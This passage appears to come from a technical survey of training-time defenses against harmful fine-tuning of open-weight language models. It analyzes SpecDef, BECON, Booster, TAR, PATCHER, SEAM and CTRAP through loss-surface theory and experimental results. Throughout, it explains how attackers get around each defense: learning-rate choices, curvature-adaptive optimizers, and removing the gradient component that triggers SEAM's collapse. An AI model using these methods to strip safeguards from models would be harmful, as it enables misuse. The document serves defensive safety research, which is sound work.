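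Rosati and colleagues expected this. Inflated singular values can also make the gradients much larger, which speeds up training as long as the steps don't diverge. The clearest case is a model that already had RepNoise, one of the defenses from the earlier comparison with Booster. At a learning rate of 0.000001, its harmful score was still about 10% after 2,597 steps. With SpecDef added at α = 1,000, all three runs passed 60% after an average of 40 steps, and none diverged. A developer who chose too small a multiplier would have been better off without SpecDef. Some of the answers counted as harmful may have been partly garbled, since the classifier sometimes flags broken text, but the model's perplexity had not yet doubled.

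The multiplier that works also depends on the task. Rosati and colleagues ran a relearning attack on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 2,500, every run diverged at all learning rates, whereas the BeaverTails attack required α = 1 million for the same result. A developer could avoid guessing by choosing a very large multiplier, since even 1 billion did little harm to the benchmark scores.

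GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar threshold. The attacker trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 in three parts of the network, at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Unmodified | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 580, none | 16, some | 10, all |
| 0.0005 | 236, none | 10, some | 10, all |
| 0.001 | 193, none | 10, all | 10, all |

More sophisticated optimizers did not get around the defense when α was large enough. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to it, and Muon reshapes each update so that no direction dominates. In the biology attack, every Sophia run diverged at α = 1,000 and every AdaHessian run at α = 10,000. Stopping Muon took the largest α. At α = 1,000 and its highest learning rate, Muon reached the target in 140 steps, compared with 316 on the unmodified model, but all its runs diverged at α = 100,000.

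The number of modified layers matters as much as the multiplier in some models. Rosati and colleagues also tested SpecDef on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after another method had removed its ability to draw nudity. Without SpecDef, an attacker who used LoRA to restore that ability obtained nudity in 119 of 205 images. With α = 10,000, the count was 83 when they modified five randomly chosen layers and zero when they modified 25. In a related test, where the attacker tried to restore the style of Van Gogh, the same 25-layer setting turned every image black.

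These experiments may not cover the lowest learning rates that would work. Rosati and colleagues took the lower limit of the usable range from undefended models, but if SpecDef can speed up training when steps remain stable, it may also lower that limit. None of the Llama sweeps goes below 0.000001, and the GPT-OSS-20B tests start at 0.0001, a common rate for LoRA. The experiments therefore show that training fails at the rates a typical user would try, but not that it fails at every rate.

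### The cost to legitimate users

SpecDef slows legitimate training along with harmful training, so it is unsuitable for the mixed-data setting. Rosati and colleagues state as a limitation that it "prevents training on all distributions". A provider could keep an unlocked copy for its customers' fine-tuning jobs and publish only the locked one, but many people download open weights to adapt them. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later work could target the singular values most relevant to harmful data, citing Zheng and colleagues as a starting point, but such targeting would bring back the problem of overlapping directions.

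*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a later method that locks models differently but has a similar effect on the learning rate. An attacker tried four learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.0001. At the highest, the locked model diverged while the unlocked one trained normally. The design also makes training slow relative to running the model, because software optimizations speed up running it much more than training it.

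Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can get around SpecDef, and a broad class of similar defenses, by restoring fast training with a linear increase in model size. They conclude that controlling the speed of training can't provide security against capable attackers, though it may deter people with little skill or computing power. They see more promise in using it to prevent accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a model's safeguards. But such a user is usually fine-tuning the model for a legitimate purpose, and SpecDef blocks that training too.

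## Should the harmful loss be flat or sharp?

Booster and Antibody try to slow harmful training by flattening the harmful loss, while SpecDef tries to slow it by making the loss surface curve more sharply. These approaches change different properties of the surface, so they conflict less than they seem to. Some other defenses act on a different loss.

| Method | Loss it acts on | Quantity it targets | Direction |
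|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Harmful | Slope | Down |
| Antibody, alignment stage | Harmful | Largest fall within a small radius, approximated by one step | Down |
| Vaccine | Alignment | Loss after the worst shift in hidden representations | Down |
| VaccineBooster | Alignment and harmful | Vaccine's quantity and Booster's | Both down |
| Unlearning with SAM | Forget loss | Highest value within a small radius | Down |
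| Zheng and colleagues' method | Harmful and legitimate tasks | Ratio of largest to smallest curvature | Up for harmful, down for legitimate |
| SpecDef | Every loss | Largest curvature | Up |
| BECON | Harmful | Slope and ratio of curvatures | Slope down, ratio up |

Nguyen and colleagues designed their defense, BECON, to give the harmful loss a gentle slope and, in some directions, strong curvature, because neither property is enough alone.

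### Why a large condition number is not enough

Suppose the harmful loss of a two-weight model is

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so the condition number is 1,000 everywhere. An attacker runs gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/1000. Each step multiplies x by 0 and y by 0.999.

| Start | Length of gradient | Starting loss | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 100 steps |
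|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.409 |
| (0, 31.6) | 31.6 | 500 | 499 | 409 |

Training finishes in one step from (1, 0), but from (0, 1), y has only fallen to 0.905 after 100 steps. Starting from (0, 31.6) gives a fairer comparison because the loss there is 500, the same as at (1, 0), and 82% of it remains after 100 steps. The condition number is the same in all three cases, but the steepness of the surface relative to its height differs. A defender who raises only the condition number doesn't control this relative steepness.

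### Why a gentle slope is not enough either

Rosati and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that lower curvature allows a larger stable learning rate. Dividing the example loss by 1,000 makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller, but it also raises the largest stable learning rate from 0.002 to 2. An attacker who raises the learning rate from 0.001 to 1 follows the same path as on the original loss, in the same number of steps.

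Uniform flattening therefore gives no protection against an attacker who chooses the learning rate. It can still help in the mixed-data setting, where the provider chooses the rate, but raising the rate to suit a customer's task reduces the benefit. In *Antibody*'s tests, Booster's harmful score rose rapidly as the learning rate increased.

Together, the two objections are a reason to make the harmful loss flat in the directions where harmful training makes progress and sharp in some others. Rosati and colleagues note that a flat direction can still slow training if sharp directions prevent the attacker from raising the learning rate. At (0, 31.6), a learning rate of 1 would cross the flat direction in one step. But it would also multiply any error in x by −999 at every step, so an error of 0.001 would grow to almost 1,000 in two steps.

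This argument assumes a constant learning rate. On an exact quadratic surface, an attacker who knew both curvatures could reach the minimum in two steps, the first at a rate of 1 and the second at 1/1000. A language model's loss surface would probably change shape over the first step, which is large.

Rosati and colleagues also looked for signs of high curvature in models with earlier defenses, including RepNoise, TAR and unlearning with SAM. The singular values of the weight matrices closely matched those of the undefended model, so these defenses do not work by inflating the weights as SpecDef does. Their preferred explanation is that the defenses flatten the loss locally, for harmful data alone, because harmful inputs mostly pass through directions that the weight matrices barely stretch. They consider this protection fragile because moderately raising the curvature, or using an optimizer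 that adapts to it, often restored fast training.

### BECON's bound on the attacker's progress

Nguyen and colleagues tie slope and curvature together in one bound. They assume that the harmful loss has a lowest value L*, that its curvature lies between two positive numbers σ_min and σ_max everywhere, and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset with a constant learning rate η. Let Gₜ be the gap between the loss after t steps and L*, and let gₜ be the gradient at that point. For κ above 2 and η between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max, the gap after T steps satisfies

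G_T ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵀ G₀ − c Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁻ⁱ⁾ ‖gᵢ‖²

where c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²) and i runs from 0 to T − 1. The first term is the starting gap, shrunk a little at each step, and a larger condition number makes it shrink more slowly. The second term subtracts an allowance for progress that grows with the squared gradients along the path. When the gradients are large, the right-hand side drops below zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

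The two-weight example shows both outcomes. From (0, 1), the bound guarantees that at least 0.29 of the initial loss of 0.5 remains after 100 steps, and the true figure is 0.41. From (1, 0), the bound is about −500 after one step, so it guarantees no protection.

The sum in the published theorem starts at i = 1, which omits the gradient at the released weights. This appears to be a mistake, since the recursion in the proof produces that term. Without it, the bound would guarantee a loss of at least 498 one step after (1, 0), where the true loss is zero. The correction helps the researchers' argument, because the gradient at release is the one a defender controls most directly.

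A defender can make the slope gentle at release, but the bound depends on the slope at every point the attacker visits, and the later slopes are harder to control. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes a similar weakness in defenses that keep fine-tuning updates out of safety-sensitive directions. It argues that this protection is temporary because curvature bends the training path back toward those directions.

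### How high can a plateau be?

A useful plateau has to be high as well as flat, because the harmful loss is also flat once a model complies. Under the same assumptions as the bound, Nguyen and colleagues prove that

½‖g‖² ≥ σ_min(L − L*)

Suppose the harmful loss is 4 above its minimum and the gradient has length 0.1. The left side is then 0.005, so σ_min can be at most 0.00125. If σ_min were 1, the gradient's length would have to be at least 2.83 for the same gap. A high plateau can therefore exist on such a surface only if the curvature is very small in at least one direction.

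If the loss is convex, it can't fall faster than its current slope on the way to the minimum. So if the current loss is 4 above the minimum and the slope is 0.1, the minimum is at least 40 units away. The simulated step in Booster and BECON is 0.1 units long.

The inequality also suggests why a slope penalty might not be enough by itself. If σ_min stays fixed, the slope can become very small only if the gap does too, so the model moves toward compliance. This would fit the unusually low harmful loss of 1.7 that Huang and colleagues measured after aligning a model with Booster. Lowering σ_min as well would let the slope shrink while the loss stays high.

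Nguyen and colleagues argue that BECON's plateau is not a harmful optimum because the harmful score before any attack is 0.67 with BECON, compared with 0.81 with ordinary alignment. These scores show that the model refuses, but not how high its harmful loss is, since Booster's model also refused reliably at a loss of 1.7.

Language models are far from meeting the theory's assumptions. Their losses can curve downward in some directions, so they are not convex. With LoRA, doubling the matrix B and halving A leaves their product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The curvature along that direction is zero at any minimum, which makes σ_min zero and the condition number infinite, with or without a defense. In practice, fine-tuning also uses small random batches and usually Adam. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes full-batch descent and leave random batches to future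 work.

If the loss isn't convex, a plateau can be high even if the minimum is close. It can also end in a steep descent just beyond the area the defender tested. The theory gives a reason to combine the two kinds of change, but it can't predict how many steps an attacker will need.

### How BECON trains the model

BECON minimizes four terms together:

f(w) + λ₁P(w) + λ₂ minₖ ‖gₖ‖² − λ₃ maxₖ ‖gₖ‖²

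Here f is the alignment loss, P is a penalty that promotes a plateau, and each gₖ is the gradient of the harmful loss on a small group of examples. The experiments use λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.1.

The plateau penalty is Booster's simulated-step penalty with a weight on each example. BECON measures how much the simulated step changes the loss on each harmful example. A softmax with a temperature of 0.5 then gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. If the losses on two examples fell by 0.3 and 0.1, their weights would be 0.60 and 0.40.

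These weights make little difference to the results. With the last two terms switched off, the weighted penalty gave Llama-2-7B harmful scores of 13.1 on film reviews, 15.9 on news and 8.9 on mathematics, compared with Booster's 14.3, 15.9 and 9.1.

The last two terms are meant to raise the condition number without computing the Hessian. BECON splits a batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups of four and computes each group's average gradient, gₖ. The Gauss-Newton matrix estimates the curvature from these gradients. Its largest singular value is at least a constant times the largest ‖gₖ‖², and its smallest nonzero singular value is at most the same constant times the smallest ‖gₖ‖². If the squared lengths were 9, 4, 4 and 1, the estimate's condition number would be at least 9. Pushing the largest and smallest lengths apart raises this lower bound.

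Like Booster, BECON uses the difference between two gradients to estimate how these lengths change with the weights. It does this only for the groups with the largest and smallest gradients, which adds two gradient computations per update. On Llama-2-7B, BECON took 5.7 hours, compared with 2.6 for RepNoise and 2.7 for TAR, but used less memory than either.

The estimate is much cruder than the quantity in the theory. Four gradients can produce at most four nonzero singular values, while the adapter's Hessian has millions. The bound uses σ_min, the smallest curvature in any direction, but the algorithm lowers only the smallest of those four values.

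The Gauss-Newton formula also requires answers sampled from the model's own predictions, but BECON uses the compliant answers in the harmful data. With those answers, a large gradient can reflect a steep slope rather than high curvature. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch and tested a version with sampled answers. Its harmful scores were within 1.7 points of the original's, so using the compliant answers does not explain the defense's success.

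### Results when part of the data is harmful

Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON on customer data that was 20% harmful. The table gives the harmful score for Booster, then for BECON.

| Model | Film reviews | News | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.3 → 11.2 | 15.9 → 13.6 | 9.1 → 3.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 28.5 → 16.2 | 19.2 → 4.2 | 22.1 → 8.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 2.9 | 2.2 → 2.5 |
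| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 → 2.7 | 2.1 → 1.3 | 6.9 → 4.8 |

BECON helped most on Gemma2-9B, the model that Booster protected least in these tests. It also had lower harmful scores than Booster on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, although some of those reductions were small. On Qwen2-7B, the differences were only two to four answers out of 699, too few to show which method is better. BECON's accuracy on the customer's task stayed within 1.3 points of Booster's in every case.

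BECON performs better relative to Booster as the share of harmful data grows. On Llama-2-7B with mathematics data, Booster did slightly better when 5% of the data was harmful (1.8 against BECON's 2.0), but at 25%, BECON scored 7.1 and Booster 13.5.

BECON also resisted harmful examples from outside BeaverTails. When 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, BECON's harmful scores were 2.7 on film reviews, 3.0 on news and 2.5 on mathematics, compared with 15.8, 14.5 and 11.3 for ordinary alignment.

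BECON had a lower harmful score on mathematics than the alignment stage of Antibody alone, 3.7 against 10.9. The full Antibody method, which also acts during fine-tuning, scored 1.2.

### Which part of BECON does the work?

The main ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, uses Llama-2-7B and mathematics data. The harmful score was 23.9 with neither addition, 20.1 with the conditioning terms alone, 10.4 with the plateau penalty alone and 3.7 with both. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the combination is crucial, as their theory suggests.

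Their other experiments complicate this conclusion. Together they give the same comparison for two more tasks:

| Alignment | Film reviews | News | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Conditioning terms alone | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| Plateau penalty alone | 13.1 | 15.9 | 10.4 or 8.9 |
| Both | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The paper reports both 10.4 and 8.9 for the plateau penalty on mathematics without explaining the difference. More importantly, the conditioning terms alone account for nearly all of the reduction in the score on film reviews and news. Adding the plateau penalty lowers the score by a further 1.3 points on one and not at all on the other.

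On Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-4B, the conditioning terms alone also cut the harmful score by 51% to 78%. On Qwen3-4B with mathematics data, they gave a lower score than the full method (3.1 against 4.8). The main ablation uses the only one of the 12 combinations of model and task in which these terms did little by themselves. The full method still had the lower score in most of the other combinations, so the plateau penalty usually helps, but the evidence that both parts are necessary is weak.

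It is also unclear whether the conditioning terms work by changing the condition number. Nguyen and colleagues support that explanation with curvature measurements taken during BECON training on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. The smallest singular value fell and the largest rose. They measured only one adapter module in the model's last block because of the computation required.

A direct adaptation of Zheng and colleagues' condition-number method to Llama-2-7B did worse than ordinary alignment on all three tasks, with harmful scores of 38.6, 38.0 and 27.8. The method estimates curvature from the model's internal features, so its weak results may come from a poor estimate rather than a flaw in the idea.

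BECON's terms could also work in a simpler way. Unlikely answers tend to produce large gradients, so rewarding a large gradient on one group of harmful examples may make compliant answers to them less likely. That would raise the harmful loss and move the model away from compliance. Measuring the harmful loss and its gradient norm after each version of the training would help separate these explanations.

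### Does Adam cancel the benefit of a small gradient?

The arguments so far concern plain gradient descent, but most of these experiments use AdamW. Like Adam, it keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then changes the weight by about ηm/√v. If every gradient becomes 100 times smaller, m and √v both shrink by the same factor, so the step stays the same. In the two-weight example, Adam makes identical progress along x from (1, 0) and along y from (0, 1), because the two gradients differ only by a constant factor of 1,000.

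This suggests that a uniformly small harmful gradient should protect a model better when the batch also contains legitimate examples. Suppose the harmful data gives one weight a constant gradient of 0.1, and a defense reduces it to 0.001. Legitimate data, when present, contributes a gradient that alternates between 1 and −1. The table shows the average change per step that the harmful data causes.

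| Training data | Harmful gradient 0.1 | Harmful gradient 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful | η | η |
| Mixed | About 0.1η | About 0.001η |

The defense reduces harmful progress 100-fold on mixed data, where the legitimate gradients keep √v close to 1, but it has no effect on harmful data alone, because Adam scales the shrunken gradients back up. Adam also adds a small constant to √v, usually 0.00000001, which would stop this rescaling only if the gradients were much smaller. With ten million trainable parameters and a gradient of length 0.1, the typical gradient for each parameter is about 3,000 times that constant.

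*Antibody* supports the mixed-data half of this argument. Its analysis shows that when harmful gradients are negligible, an update on a mixed batch is almost the same as an update on the legitimate examples alone. The analysis covers plain gradient steps, and the paper warns that small harmful gradients can still add up over many updates.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues also fit the argument. Vaccine is a useful comparison because it does not target the slope of the harmful loss. After fine-tuning on mathematics data that was 20% harmful, Llama-2-7B had harmful scores of 23.6 with Vaccine, 9.1 with Booster and 3.7 with BECON. After the same 20 passes over only harmful data, the scores were 30.0, 24.3 and 27.5, so most of the advantage of a flatter harmful loss had disappeared.

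This is weak evidence that Adam is the cause, because the two tests may contain different numbers of harmful examples, and a strong enough attack would make any set of defenses perform about equally. With the attack halved to 10 passes, Booster scored 2.6 and BECON 3.4, both still below Vaccine's 8.3. If Adam cancelled the whole benefit of a small gradient, something else would have to explain that gap.

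Experiments by Rosati and colleagues provide more direct evidence against the simple form of the argument. They used AdamW to try to restore hazardous knowledge to defended models. In the runs where RepNoise and two unlearning methods resisted the attack, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing despite Adam's rescaling.

Variation between batches could explain why. Suppose the gradient for one weight alternates between 0.011 and −0.009. Its average is 0.001 but its typical size is 0.01, so Adam moves the weight at a tenth of the full rate. This happens because opposite signs cancel in Adam's running average of the gradient but not in its running average of the squared gradient. A defense can therefore slow Adam even on purely harmful data if it shrinks the shared part of the harmful examples' gradients more than the differences between them. Booster's penalty may do this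 to some extent, since it acts on the average gradient of a batch.

No study cited here tests the argument directly. A direct test would fine-tune the same defended model on the same harmful examples for the same number of steps, with and without legitimate examples in each batch, and run each condition once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent.

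## What if the simulated attack is longer, or is made to damage the model?

Booster, Antibody and BECON all simulate one harmful step of length 0.1, but a real attack takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Some researchers therefore simulate much more of the attack during training. Others accept that an attacker will move the weights a long way, and they try to make that movement ruin the model.

### Self-destructing models

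Longer simulations predate Booster. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted released models to be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do as well to start from scratch. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop adjusts the original weights w to minimize

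d(w) − (1/K) Σₖ h(wₖ)

where d is the loss on a task the developer wants to keep and wₖ is the copy after k steps of the simulated attack. The outer loop thus looks for weights from which the harmful loss is still high after an attack.

The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies with all pronouns replaced by "they" and "their". The model had to recognize each person's profession but resist learning to recognize gender. Attackers could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps. With 16 simulated steps, the model was about as hard to train to recognize gender as a randomly initialized one. With no simulated steps, the method had no apparent effect.

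The experiment also showed that rewarding a high loss can fail when a task has only two possible answers. The model can reach a high loss by always choosing the wrong answer, and an attacker can then recover the information by swapping the answers. Henderson and colleagues corrected for this by letting the simulated attacker rescale the model's outputs.

### TAR: keeping the safeguard in place after 64 steps

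Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought this approach to a model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has a safeguard and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps with an attack drawn from a varied set.
2. At regular points along the way, measure a "tamper-resistance loss", which is low if the safeguard still works.
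3. Apply the gradients measured at those points to the original weights. Like Booster's shortcut, this treats the attack as a fixed displacement.
4. In the same update, train on harmless text to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. To protect against the relearning of hazardous knowledge, TAR instead maximizes the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack. Unlike the loss, entropy has an upper limit, which it reaches when every token is equally likely. To protect refusals, TAR uses a loss that is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

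Booster penalizes the amount by which a simulated attack lowers the harmful loss, while TAR uses only the loss after the attack. Suppose the attack lowers the harmful loss from 1.7 to 1.6 on one model and from 9 to 8 on another. Booster's penalty is 0.1 for the first model and 1 for the second, so it favors the first. TAR's approach favors the second because its loss is still higher after the attack.

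Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions, where random guessing would score 25%, and on general-knowledge questions. RMU is the unlearning method mentioned earlier.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
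|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge inaccessible, but lowered general knowledge scores by 8 to 13 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original model. TAR also lowered the conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3.

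As Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack (the inner loop) from 8 to 64 steps, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer in a 1,000-step attack. The type of simulated attack also mattered. Some attackers trained the model on harmless text before the biology texts, and adding a short version of this attack to TAR's training lowered their accuracy from 58.7% to 29.7%. Even a long simulation may therefore leave the model clearly vulnerable to types of attack it didn't include.

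### PATCHER: reusing one long attack

TAR has to run a new simulated attack for every update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs a longer attack and uses the result many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ, as an "attack vector". It then makes 1,000 updates to the original model that minimize

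½f(w + δ) + ½f(w)

where f is the alignment loss. The model learns to refuse both before and after the displacement. PATCHER then computes a new attack vector from the updated weights, for a total of 15 rounds. That takes 4,500 simulated steps. Running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

PATCHER resembles SAM applied to the alignment loss, but it moves the weights in the direction set by harmful training, and much farther than SAM does. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the first of the 300 steps moves them a distance of about 0.4, four times as far as Booster's simulated step.

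The paper's theory supports both design choices. Let T_train be the length of the simulated attack and T_test that of the real one. For a small learning rate η, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

where M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the attacker's loss and the alignment loss, and G limits the ratio of their gradients. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. The first remains even when the lengths match, because PATCHER ignores how the attack would change if it started from slightly different weights. Reusing a vector of T steps for k updates adds about η²M₋M₊Tk, which is small if η is small enough. The analysis assumes plain gradient descent and an attacker who uses the defender's own harmful data.

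The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attacker trained all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The language model Qwen3-Max then judged the answers to three sets of harmful requests. The attack success rates were 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% after ordinary alignment, and 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5% with PATCHER. Booster did slightly worse than ordinary alignment, and TAR did much worse.

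The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on which model grades the answers. In the paper, four other models also graded them. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three sets of requests.

| Judge | Ordinary alignment | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 38.2% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 35.1% | 15.7% |
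| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 24.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 27.6% | 11.5% |

PATCHER has the lowest rate in every row, but it lowers the rate relative to ordinary alignment by 59% with Qwen3-Max and by only 22% to 27% with the others. The paper doesn't explain why the score for ordinary alignment changes so much more than PATCHER's.

Simulating 50 steps gave little protection, and most of the benefit had appeared by 300 steps. Renewing the attack vector more often also helped. On AdvBench, one of the three sets of requests, the attack success rate was 8.8% when PATCHER used each vector for 200 updates and 18.2% when it used each for 1,000. Alignment with PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary alignment and 3.32 hours for Booster.

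PATCHER's protection weakened against attacks unlike those it had simulated. When the attacker raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005, the attack's average success rate rose to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% after ordinary alignment. With harmful examples from a different dataset, ToxicDPO, the success rate on AdvBench was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% without it.

### SEAM: opposing the harmful and legitimate gradients

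SEAM is designed to make harmful training damage the model's general abilities, rather than to preserve refusals through a long attack. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes it as a trap that couples harmful training to legitimate training.

Let ℓ be the loss on ordinary instructions and answers, which this section calls the legitimate loss, and let q be its gradient. As before, g is the harmful gradient. The cosine similarity between the two is

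c = g·q / (‖g‖‖q‖)

The cosine c between the harmful-loss gradient g and the legitimate-loss gradient q is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A small harmful step −ηg, where η is the learning rate, changes the legitimate loss by about −ηc‖g‖‖q‖, so the legitimate loss rises if c is negative. For example, if ‖g‖ = 2, ‖q‖ = 1, c = −0.5 and η = 0.01, the step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.04 and raises the legitimate loss by about 0.01.

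SEAM minimizes the sum of the alignment loss, 0.01c, and a term that falls as the harmful loss rises. Minimizing the last term raises the harmful loss, so the attacker has to lower it further, which gives the attack more opportunity to damage the model.

Calculating how c changes with the weights requires second derivatives. If ḡ and q̄ are the two gradients scaled to length 1, the exact gradient of c is

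∇c = H_h(q̄ − cḡ)/‖g‖ + H_ℓ(ḡ − cq̄)/‖q‖

where H_h and H_ℓ are the Hessians of the harmful and legitimate losses. Wang and colleagues estimate both terms with the finite-difference method that Booster uses, shifting the weights by 0.001 times each vector in parentheses. Booster can ignore most of the turning of the harmful gradient because its main aim is to shorten it. SEAM has to keep that part of the calculation because turning the gradients is its purpose.

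Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B by training all its weights on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. Their harmfulness score is a classifier's average rating of the answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the harmful scores above. General accuracy is the average accuracy on four benchmarks. All figures are averages of 20 runs.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General accuracy, undefended | General accuracy, SEAM |
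|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2% | 26.6% |

The SEAM model continued to refuse under weak attacks but produced strings of punctuation and common words under strong ones. The cosine term appears to cause this collapse. When Wang and colleagues cut the term's weight from 0.01 to 0.0001, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 left the model both harmful (67.5) and capable (47.3%).

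Results on other models were weaker. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 while general accuracy stays above 30%. By that standard, two of the attacks in their appendix succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B reached a harmfulness of 12.6 with 35.5% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.00005, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5 with 40.4% at 0.0001. Both were still far less harmful than the undefended models, which scored about 75 to 78. SEAM also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

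### CTRAP: collapsing into one repeated word

CTRAP specifies what the damaged model should do. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, choose a fixed token, such as "error", and define a collapse loss that is low when the model predicts that token whatever the conversation. Training minimizes

f(w) + λ·C(w − αg)

where C is the collapse loss on general dialogue and both λ and α are 0.1. In CTRAP, f also includes ordinary helpful answers, so the model has to behave normally at w and collapse after the simulated step. Since CTRAP doesn't scale the harmful gradient to length 1, the step gets shorter as the gradient shrinks.

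Yi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 to 500 purely harmful examples, and on film reviews of which 5% to 25% were harmful. These are the average harmful scores:

| Model | Harmful data only: ordinary | Booster | CTRAP | Mixed data: ordinary | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.2 | 25.2 | 10.4 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.4 | 26.8 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
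| Gemma2-9B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 5.2 | 16.2 | 10.2 | 2.1 |

For Gemma2-9B on harmful data, the paper's summary appears to swap the averages for Booster and RepNoise, so the table uses the average of the paper's detailed results. CTRAP's main advantage over Booster is on purely harmful data, where Booster's gentler slope gave little protection. CTRAP's results also depend on the step size, α. With 100 harmful examples, the score was 8.4 at α = 0.05, 2.2 at 0.1 and 10.8 at 0.5.

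A low harmful score alone doesn't show that a model has collapsed. Yi and colleagues give an example in which the attacked model repeats "error", and they plot the collapse loss during training. They write that this loss rises as the trap takes effect, although by their formula it should fall. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they do not report results on general benchmarks after an attack.

### Two losses along one direction

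A flatness penalty changes how one loss behaves along the harmful direction, while SEAM and CTRAP change how a second loss behaves along it. For example, the two-weight model has a harmful loss of 5x² + 0.05y² and released weights of x = 1, y = 10. Suppose its legitimate loss is ½(x − 2)². At the released weights, the harmful gradient is (10, 1) and the legitimate gradient is (−1, 0), so their cosine similarity is −0.995.

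As before, one harmful step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the harmful loss from 10 to 4.9 and raises the legitimate loss from 0.5 to 2. Booster would try to shrink the 5.1 drop in harmful loss. SEAM would allow that drop but ensure that the legitimate loss rises with it. Legitimate training, which moves x toward 2, likewise raises the harmful loss.

In the example, an attacker can also avoid the trap by removing the part of each step that raises the legitimate loss, which leaves only movement along y. The harmful loss could then fall slowly from 10 to 5 without any damage. In general, if the cosine between the two gradients is c, the remaining part of the harmful gradient is √(1 − c²) times as long as the original. Even at a cosine of −0.9, it keeps 44% of its length, and each small step lowers the harmful loss by about 19% as much as the original step would.

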